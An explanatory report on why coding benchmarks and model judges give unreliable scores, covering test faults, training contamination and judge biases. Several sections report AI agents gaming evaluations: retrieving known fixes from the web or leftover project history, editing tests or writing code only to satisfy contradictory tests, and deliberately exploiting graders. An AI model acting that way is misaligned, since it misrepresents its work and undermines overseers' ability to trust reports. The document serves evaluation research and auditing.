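OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of a second review, published in February. The company selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

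| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular way of writing the fix ("narrow") | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check functions that the description leaves out ("wide") | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One narrow test comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had asked for its diagrams to show the data types that programmers write into their code. The developers' fix included a new function, "get_annotation", which their tests import by name, but the problem description never mentions that name. A model's fix can produce exactly the diagrams the user wanted and still fail, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks any diagram.

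The example of wide tests comes from SymPy, the algebra program. Its developers had fixed three reported problems with one function in a single change. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root in a certain kind of equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

SWE-bench's automatic filter could not catch either fault because it runs the tests only on the old code and the developers' fix, which contains whatever the tests require. The three engineers who reviewed each problem in 2024 missed these faults too.

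### What the 59.4% does and does not imply

The audit found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3, a strong model, often failed them. Unfair tests are more common among such problems. o3's patches regularly passed the tests for the other 362 problems, so those tests are not impossible to pass. The audit did not examine them, however, and some may still reject other correct patches or accept wrong ones.

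The 59.4% is also compatible with METR's study, in which maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one of 27 problems from the same benchmark, because the two figures count different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests would reject some correct patch, even if no model had written one, while METR counted failed patches that were good enough to merge. Most patches that fail are wrong, even when the tests are also unfair. Maintainers also turn down working code for its style, so METR's figure could leave out a patch that solved the problem but failed an unfair test.

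METR's sample is also small and wasn't random. One in 27 is compatible with a rate from about 0.1% to 19%, and the patches came from three projects, none of them pylint or SymPy. An evaluator can therefore accept both that a sizable minority of the problems have unfair tests and that a given failed patch is still more likely to be bad than to be a good patch rejected by an unfair test.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the benchmark would be 83.6%. The best models scored close to that. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI, its developer, had identified as almost impossible.

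### Evidence that models had seen the answers

One of the 31 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests require a new parameter called "edit_only", which isn't explicitly requested in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct suggestion that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. That information is in Django's release notes but not in the task.

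OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, the developers' fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get another model to reveal the same details. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash this way, and all three reproduced parts of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a problem's ID number and returned the details of the task and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word.

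In this method, the questioner holds the answer and can give it away, so OpenAI had another model check for such leaks and reviewed the published transcripts by hand. The transcripts are convincing evidence that the models had the fixes in their training data, though the fixes may have come from the projects themselves and not from copies of the benchmark. They don't show how many of the 500 problems a model had memorized, or how many points it gained from doing so.

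The gain could be large, because the 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Some of those passes may have been good guesses, since a programmer who knows a project's naming conventions can sometimes predict a function's name. Either way, part of the score depended on information that the tasks did not provide. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

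### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks that usually need larger changes. Each task includes a written list of requirements, meant to prevent hidden ones. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged after reading the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

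| Fault | Usual result |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify | False fail |
| The prompt leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce | False fail |
| The prompt contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behavior | False fail |
| The tests cover too little of the requested change | False pass |

The two reviews differed most on the last fault. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals could be too low. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than a year after making it.

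#### How a model can pass broken tasks

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. It failed only 19.7% of the tasks, so even if every failure was on a broken task, the broken tasks it passed make up at least 10.3% of the total, or about 75 tasks. The minimum is 7.7% with the agents' figure of 27.4%, and 14.4% with the engineers' figure.

Tests that cover too little explain some of this, because they are easy to pass. If the model passed every task with that fault, those tasks would account for 9.4 of the 14.4 points by the engineers' count, and 4.1 of the 7.7 by the agents' count. That would still leave at least 4 to 5% of the benchmark, around 30 tasks, that the model passed even though the tests required something the prompt left out or contradicted.

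A model can pass a "broken" test legitimately, because such a test rejects some correct solutions but not necessarily all of them. For example, a model that follows the project's conventions may happen to choose the name the test expects. The model may instead have memorized the fix, though OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

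A model with tools can also look up the fix during the run. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro. According to Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, 63% of the successful runs retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web and sometimes from later versions of the code that the benchmark had left on the machine. When Cursor blocked both sources, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

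The 63% and the 14-point drop are compatible because Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could have worked out most of the answers it looked up. Passes with a retrieved fix made up about 55% of all tasks, so its score would have fallen by about 55 points if it had needed the fix every time. Some of the 14-point drop may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation. But open access clearly distorts comparisons, because a company comparing the two Claude models would have mistaken much of the newer one's ability to find fixes for skill at writing them.

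Other organizations noticed the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's history. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* describes running that benchmark without network access and deleting all project history after the date of the issue.

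#### Repairing the benchmark

In October 2026 researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Those 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the repaired tasks had not necessarily been giving wrong scores. For 223 tasks the only specific change was to the grading files, often so that they ran only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection. Another 15 repairs fixed no fault.

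The most common fault in the instructions was again a requirement that appeared only in the tests. This affected 141 tasks. In one, the program had to report an application's name. The instruction said to use the name of the application's folder, which gave "Sample.app" in two test setups, but the tests expected "Sample". The corrected instruction says that the program removes the ".app" ending.

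When the developers' fix added a behavior and a hidden test checked it, the researchers always required the instruction to mention that behavior without explaining how the developers implemented it. They never rewrote an instruction to agree with a wrong test, and they usually discarded a task if its tests were at fault.

Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, failing four, so the tests rejected at most four correct patches from that model. This is a great improvement on a benchmark where about 30% of the tasks were broken. But the score probably makes the tests look more reliable than they are, because Dan and colleagues found faulty tasks by studying the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, then repaired or removed those whose tests had rejected a reasonable patch. Correct patches from a model that writes code differently may still fail more often. The score also doesn't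 rule out memorized fixes, since closing the network doesn't change what was in the training data.

After the repair, several models score above 95%, which makes the best ones hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore also report scores on a subset of 51 hard tasks, where the same 11 systems range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

### Tests that accept wrong work

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model had failed, so it was well suited to finding unfair tests but not lenient ones. Lenient tests tend to go unnoticed because developers have little reason to complain when their model passes.

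The usual way to expose false passes is to run more tests on the answers that passed. *EvalPlus* did this for HumanEval in 2023. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* describes how a language model proposed new inputs and a program altered them to produce many more. The larger collection revealed a good deal of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. Most of the added tests were redundant, because a version with one 47th as many tests was about as effective. A few well-chosen inputs, such as an empty list, a negative number or the last day of a return window, catch most of the errors.

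*Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses the drop in a model's score between the two versions to measure how fragile its code is. This is reasonable for HumanEval, where the task descriptions are nearly complete. In a task with hidden requirements, additional tests could also lower the score of correct code.

#### The agent that did nothing

Agents have more ways to pass a test by accident. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which treats task validity and outcome validity separately. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. The checklist also covers how a benchmark's makers report its limits.

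Their best-known example is τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that grades agents on the final state of the database. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The database should then stay as it was, so an agent that never replies passes. These tasks make up 38% of the airline set, so an agent that returns only empty answers scores 38%. A GPT-4o agent that held conversations and looked up bookings had scored 35%.

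The shop's refund template from the previous section has the same weakness. A refund is the wrong decision in half of its items, so a silent agent would score 50% if a program checked only the payment records. Each of those items also needs a check that the agent told the customer about the refusal. If that is impractical, the evaluator should publish the silent agent's score beside the others, so that readers can see how little a score of 55% would mean.

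Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, with outcome validity in seven and with reporting in all ten. The errors went in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent could overwrite the tests | A score of 100% was possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests varied the numbers but not the shape of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
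| OSWorld (using a computer) | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | One agent's score in the browser section 28 points too low |

They then applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark still in development, and reduced its overestimation by 33 points. Later benchmarks have adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through it item by item and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap.

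The headline figures are mostly worst cases. The 100% on SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by exploiting the benchmark's faults, and no company had to withdraw a result because of it. Whether such faults matter depends on how often models exploit them.

### Passing the test without doing the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models break instructions to pass tests. It takes coding tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, if a function should return 2, a test might require 3. The prompt tells the model to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. The model can therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, either by editing the tests or by writing code only to satisfy them.

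GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks with one changed value. It still passed 54% of tasks in which two tests plainly contradicted each other. Rates were much lower on short, self-contained problems, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one changed value.

The models in this experiment could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts with feedback. SWE-bench hides its tests, so these rates do not mean that three quarters of GPT-5's ordinary SWE-bench passes were false. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate fell almost to zero, but scores on the original tasks also fell. When the models could read the tests but not edit them, these scores recovered, and some false passes remained.

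The wording of the prompt mattered just as much. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the impossible tasks under a loose prompt to pass all the tests, but 1% under a prompt to stop and explain any faulty test. The loose prompt was contradictory, so part of the 92% reflects a poor instruction. Giving the model a way to flag a task for a person also helped. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

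Language models can find many false passes by reading transcripts, but they do much better on simple cases. In the same experiments, they caught 86% to 89% of false passes on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared model judges with additional hidden tests and with a program that detects edited test files, and found the judges highly effective in unambiguous cases.

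#### How often it happens in real evaluations

In the largest audit of real passes, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (September 2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues examined 3,810 transcripts that had passed on five agent benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the ability the task is meant to test, and a "violation" if the transcript also shows that the agent deliberately exploited the evaluation. In one unearned pass without enough evidence to be a violation, the agent wrote all seven tests it was asked for but put them in a new file when the task required an existing one.

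On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 68%. The share was lower for the newest models, at 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, no model in the comparisons exceeded 13%. The high figures on SWE-bench Pro therefore reflect how exposed its answers were as much as they reflect the models.

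Luo and colleagues warn that the drop may not be due to better behavior, because access to the network and to project history differed between runs. Selection has a smaller effect. A model that stops copying an answer may fail the task, which removes that task from its passes. But the difference is still large on the 36 tasks that both models passed, where Claude Fable 5 had violations on 67% and its successor on 11%.

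Models made these judgements, and the check against human labels was small. Two of the researchers labeled 39 transcripts and agreed on 31. The models' verdicts matched all 31, but the comparison excluded the other eight, which were presumably the hardest.

### How to audit a set of tests

An audit starts with submissions whose correct verdict the evaluator already knows. Suppose the task is to repair the kettle shop's software, which refuses refunds on day 30 although the policy allows them:

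| Submission | Right verdict | What the wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | A broken test, or missing software on the machine |
| No change at all | Fail | The tests do not check the bug |
| A fix by someone who has read only the instruction | Pass | A hidden requirement |
| A patch that always gives a refund | Fail | No test for day 31 |
| A patch that gives refunds only on day 30 | Fail | No test for earlier days |

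The first two runs need little compute, so they can be done for every item. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes and the empty patch fails on all 642 of their tasks. Zhong and colleagues ran the same two submissions against tests meant to be impossible, which both should fail. This check led them to remove 8.8% of their one-value changes to SWE-bench tests and 3.4% of the contradictory ones. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task because it proves that the task can be solved.

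These two runs aren't enough. The pylint task passes both, because the developers' fix contains "get_annotation" and the unchanged code fails. Exposing the hidden name takes a different correct solution, written by someone who has seen neither the tests nor the reference. Dan and colleagues required such a solution for the repairs from their audits, and used an edited instruction only if a second engineer's solution passed. One solution can still happen to match the reference, so it helps to have several, especially from people who would approach the problem differently.

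#### Reading the surprising results

The next step is to run some models and read the transcripts behind results that look wrong. If a strong model never passes a task in 100 attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first. An audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks that required a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location, so a correct script saved elsewhere would fail. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking easy tasks that every agent fails, and hard tasks that agents pass while failing easy ones.

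Unexpectedly good results deserve the same suspicion as bad ones. At Poolside, a company that trains coding models, a model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over one weekend, to about 64%. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the team looked for a fault because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The benchmark's machines still held the later project history, including the fixes. The team would have missed this if it had read only the transcripts of failed attempts.

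An evaluator should also read a few passing attempts that look ordinary, because a fault that helps every model a little produces no jump or outlier in the scores.

#### Models flag, people decide

A person can't read hundreds of long tasks with equal care, so recent audits have a model read them all and report possible faults with evidence. People then decide which faults are real. In the SWE-bench Pro repair, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. They left 45 unchanged because the flag was wrong, so deleting every flagged task would have removed those 45 sound ones.

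Models also miss faults. When Dan and colleagues rechecked the whole set before release, they found 94 tasks with a hidden requirement that no one had flagged in the last round of audits. The flags had led to the repair or removal of only 47 tasks with that fault. Most of the 94 needed only a short addition, but without it a correct patch could fail.

For this reason, people should also check a random sample of the items that the model did not flag. Suppose a model flags 60 of 300 items and people confirm that 45 of them are faulty. That suggests an error rate of 15%. People then check 40 of the other 240 items and find four faulty ones. At that rate, the model missed 24 faulty items, which raises the estimate to 69 items, or 23% of the set. Because the sample is small, the number missed could be from about 7 to 57, but 15% was clearly too low.

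Repairs need testing too. Luo and colleagues describe a task where they blocked the agent's access to a hidden solution, then repeated the commands from the old transcript and confirmed that they no longer reached it. When they ran the task afresh, one of seven attempts found another copy of the protected material elsewhere on the machine. They removed that copy and ran the task again, and got one legitimate pass, which showed that the repairs had not made the task impossible.

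Finally, evaluators should publish their findings with the scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail that includes the results of audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score is the most useful of these for someone choosing a model. If the ranking stays the same on the clean items, the faults probably don't affect the choice. If two models change places, the evaluator knows which transcripts to read.

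## The errors that model judges make

A model judge has no written condition that an auditor can compare with the task, so researchers test judges by experiment. They change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, and count how often the verdict changes. Repeating the comparison with nothing changed shows how often the verdict changes by chance.

### Which answer comes first

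A judge has position bias if it favors the first or second answer because of its position. Zheng and colleagues reported this bias in 2023. They measured it by giving the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and evaluators still do.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. In 80 pairs the same answer wins both times, in 15 whichever answer comes first wins, and in 5 whichever comes second wins. The flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order, is 20%. The first position wins 110 of the 200 comparisons, or 55%, which is 5 percentage points above the 50% expected without position bias. Both numbers are worth reporting because if the 20 flips had split evenly, the first position would have won exactly half the comparisons, and the judge would have looked unbiased while still changing its verdict on a fifth of the pairs.

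*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the first position's share of wins was within half a point of 50% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, it differed from 50% by 19.2 points, so one position won about 69% of the time. Small, cheap models generally did worst, but newer models weren't always better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and the older GPT-4o by 4.5. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison even, so some of these judges may do better in normal use.

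Position has more influence when the right verdict is hard to find. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items on subjects such as mathematics and coding, labeled for correctness instead of preference. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13% to 38%. Two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less often on the harder set.

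*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. The smallest of its eight judges flipped on 32% of the pairs, and four MiniMax models flipped on 12% to 15%.

The usual remedy is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. This takes twice as many judgments but gives neither position an advantage. Randomizing the order takes no extra judgments and stops position from favoring one model on average, though individual verdicts can still be wrong. Neither method makes the judge better at comparing answers. If its verdict changes with the order on 38% of the pairs, the evaluator has no usable verdict on those pairs.

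### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A judge may also give different verdicts on identical inputs. Test-retest reliability measures how well a judge agrees with itself in this case, with 1 for perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges with the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, set to zero. They found an average reliability of 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Earlier studies they cite found that judges repeated their verdict over 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% at a temperature of 1.

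A judge can be highly reliable and still biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability in the study, 0.992, and the worst position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, and its first-position share was off by 12.5 points. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox", but it is easy to explain, because a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Only these two of the 16 judges combined high reliability with strong position bias. Still, an evaluator who tested the judges only by rerunning them would rate Qwen 3 8B the best.

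Taking a majority vote over several runs helps only if the runs make different mistakes. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right 84% of the time. But Yang, Hou and Yang found that repeated votes on LLMBar were strongly correlated, at 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. Predictions of the majority's accuracy were off by a median of about 8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes, and by less than one when they allowed for the correlation. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

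Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found more benefit from voting, most of it from the first three to five votes. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items drawn from research reports and the transcripts of coding agents. Each item asks whether the work meets one criterion, and people labeled the right answer. Judges are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50.

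They also tried different prompts on six judges. A strict prompt, which required explicit and complete evidence that the work met the criterion, raised one Qwen model's score on coding transcripts by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These tests used a fifth of the benchmark, or fewer than 200 coding items, so differences of a few points mean little. But these two changes were large, so an evaluator can't assume that a prompt that improves one judge will improve another.

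Asking a judge about several criteria in one call is riskier when the work being graded is long. With four or five criteria in a call, every judge tested did worse on the coding transcripts, often by more than ten points. On the research reports, which were about a seventh as long, the changes were small, and some were improvements.

### Length and layout

To test whether a judge favors length itself, researchers can add text that contributes nothing to an answer, or have a model rewrite the answer at a different length with the same content. Checking only whether longer answers win more often isn't enough, because longer answers may contain more of what the user needs.

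Yang, Hou and Yang added the same harmless padding to answers and measured a length bias of 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a preference for longer answers in three. The fourth, Skywork, had none, which the paper suggests may be due to differences in training.

Norman and colleagues report a much smaller effect. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, and they conclude that length is no longer a major concern under a standard pairwise prompt. Their result is weaker evidence than the padding experiment. If better answers tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length, so values this close to zero for every judge may mean that the measure is insensitive. Length bias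 has probably shrunk since 2023, but evaluators still need to test the judge they use.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that layout disturbs judges more than wording does. The paper describes a program of the same name, from the research organization RAND, that creates altered copies of test items and checks whether a judge still gives the expected score. The researchers used it to test four judges. Some copies differed from the original only in extra blank lines, spaces or indentation. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges matched the expected score for 35% to 53% of these copies, depending on the change, and for 60% of paraphrased copies.

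But on the essays, the judges did no better with identical copies, where the average was 37.5%, so most of the mismatches in the layout tests probably had other causes. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the average was 68% for identical copies and 50% to 62% for copies with a new layout. This suggests that layout had an effect, but its size is very uncertain because each test had only about ten items. Unless the judge has to grade layout, a program can strip extra spaces and blank lines before the judge receives the answer.

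### A judge's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor answers that it wrote. It matters most when the judge is also one of the models being compared. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and experts pick those answers 65% of the time, only the extra five percentage points could be bias.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for the quality of each answer by subtracting a trusted judgment of it from the judge's own score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows why this correction is necessary. Of the ten judges in that study, Kimi K2.6 gave the largest advantage to texts it had selected itself, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished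 good texts from bad, they found no positive self-preference.

#### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Comparing a judge's verdict with a trusted one may not reveal why the judge erred. Suppose a judge gets a question wrong and then chooses its own answer over a correct one. It may have done so because it wrote the answer, or because it can't solve the question and would have accepted any plausible mistake.

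*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65% of being the better answer, compared with 42% for wrong answers from another model. Only the 23-point difference is evidence of self-preference. On a set of mathematics problems, the older Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 28% and other models' wrong answers slightly more, so this test showed no evidence of self-preference.

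Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured exceeded this control. The rest was ordinary failure to recognize a wrong answer. The bias beyond the control reached 13 to 19 points on MMLU for the larger Qwen2.5 models but was absent in many other cases. Most of the judges date from 2024, and for subjective tasks the "correct" verdicts came from other models.

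#### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models with a different method:

1. Each model answers the same 100 questions.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are not among the 20, score every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to a question count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25.
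3. Each model compares its own answer with an equal one from another model, in both orders. It counts as choosing its own answer only if it does so both times.
4. For a baseline, the model compares equal answers from two other models, one of which the researchers have designated as the target.

The bias is the rate at which the model chooses its own answer minus the rate at which it chooses the target. These are five of the 20 results:

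| Judge | Chooses its own answer | Chooses the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Neutral results can be misleading. Llama-3.2-3B almost never chose the same answer when the order of the answers was reversed, so it showed no self-preference only because position determined nearly all its verdicts.

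The method depends heavily on what counts as equal. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, twice the threshold. The researchers checked their classification against groupings by three experts, and it matched on about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs. The results don't show that a model recognizes its own writing, though the score is distorted for someone comparing models whether or not it does. A judge that favors heavily formatted answers, and also writes them, would choose its own even if it couldn't tell who wrote them. The baseline doesn't remove this effect, because it averages over answers in other models' styles.

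Stronger models were not reliably less biased toward their own answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat was among the best at identifying clearly better answers but had the largest self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues reduced the bias by having judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and taking the majority choice. This reduced self-preference in four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. The reduction for LongCat-Flash-Chat was 69.9%, so the other three improved much less on average. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict had inconsistent effects, both in this study and in the one by Roytburg and colleagues.

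#### Related models

A judge may also favor models from its own family or models that behave similarly to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings of both preferences, including a preference for the judge's own family when grading with rubrics. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes "preference leakage", in which a model trains on text from the judge or a related model and then gets higher scores because its writing resembles that text.

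The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a family that isn't in the comparison. This may not be enough, because developers rarely disclose whose text they trained on. A second judge from another family is a useful check. If the two judges rank the models differently, people should read the answers on which the judges disagree.

### Numbers on a scale

A judge that can tell which of two essays is better may still score both wrongly. In the study by Yang, Hu and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same 2,000 answers. Their scores were identical for 17% of the answers and within half a point for 72%. The rank correlation was 0.66, so they often put the answers in a different order. If most answers score between 8 and 9.5 on the ten-point scale, half a point is a third of the range in use.

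Dev and colleagues tested judges on essays that a model had written to deserve a particular score from 1 to 6. The judges gave exactly that score to 58% to 77% of the essays. On average they were off by a quarter to half a point, so most errors were small. A ranking of these essays would be fairly accurate, but a rule such as "pass everything with at least 4" would misclassify many essays near the boundary.

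Yang, Hou and Yang found that stronger judges were less sensitive to how finely a scale is divided. The more common remedy is to replace the scale with yes-or-no criteria. The judges that Dev and colleagues studied did better on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts than on the essays, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels for RuVerBench because graded labels would require more subjective decisions about what each number means.

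A judge's score can also conflict with its explanation. Dev and colleagues often saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark and replaced it there with Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the problem. Evaluators should store each score with its explanation and read some of these pairs.

### Answers with no content

A judge makes an error when it picks a winner between two identical answers. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs of identical answers, some of which were empty or contained only spaces. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* names the error after the signal that a camera sensor produces in complete darkness.

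Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 40 comparisons of two empty answers and all 40 comparisons of two blank ones. Each set of 40 repeated a single prompt, so these errors are weaker evidence of a general problem than errors on 80 different prompts would be. The same judge correctly returned a tie all 40 times when the identical answers contained text. In a later test on 102 new items, two larger Qwen models never picked a winner between identical answers.

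A stricter prompt can reduce false preferences, but it can also make a judge miss real differences. When one of those two models, Qwen2.5-32B, compared a good answer with a worse one, it chose correctly 82% of the time under a neutral prompt and 59% under a strict one. In an earlier experiment with the same model, most of the correct choices lost under a strict prompt became ties. A judge that always returns a tie would pass the test with identical answers, so evaluators also need pairs with a clear winner.

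An empty answer can also score well when the judge grades it alone. If the criteria are that a reply makes no false promises and stays polite, a blank reply arguably meets both. Usami and colleagues cite earlier work in which "null models", which return the same text whatever the question, achieved high win rates on benchmarks that use model judges. A program can reject empty answers before they reach the judge. To check for other failures of this kind, the evaluator can submit a blank answer, an irrelevant one and a fixed text to the complete grading system and publish their scores, which is the same check as running an agent that does nothing.

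### Questions the judge cannot solve

In 2023, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to some mathematics questions that it could have solved. The problem is worse when the judge can't find the answer. In the control condition of the study by Roytburg and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B compared a correct answer with another model's wrong one on MMLU questions that Qwen had answered incorrectly. It gave the wrong answer an average probability of about 50%, no better than chance.

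The best judges have improved greatly at recognizing correct answers. Norman and colleagues measured this on JudgeBench with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Judge | Release | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

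MT-Bench, which records what people prefer, hardly shows the improvement. A weak judge can also score well on it. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. An evaluator who needs a judge for technical answers would learn little from how often the judge agrees with people's preferences.

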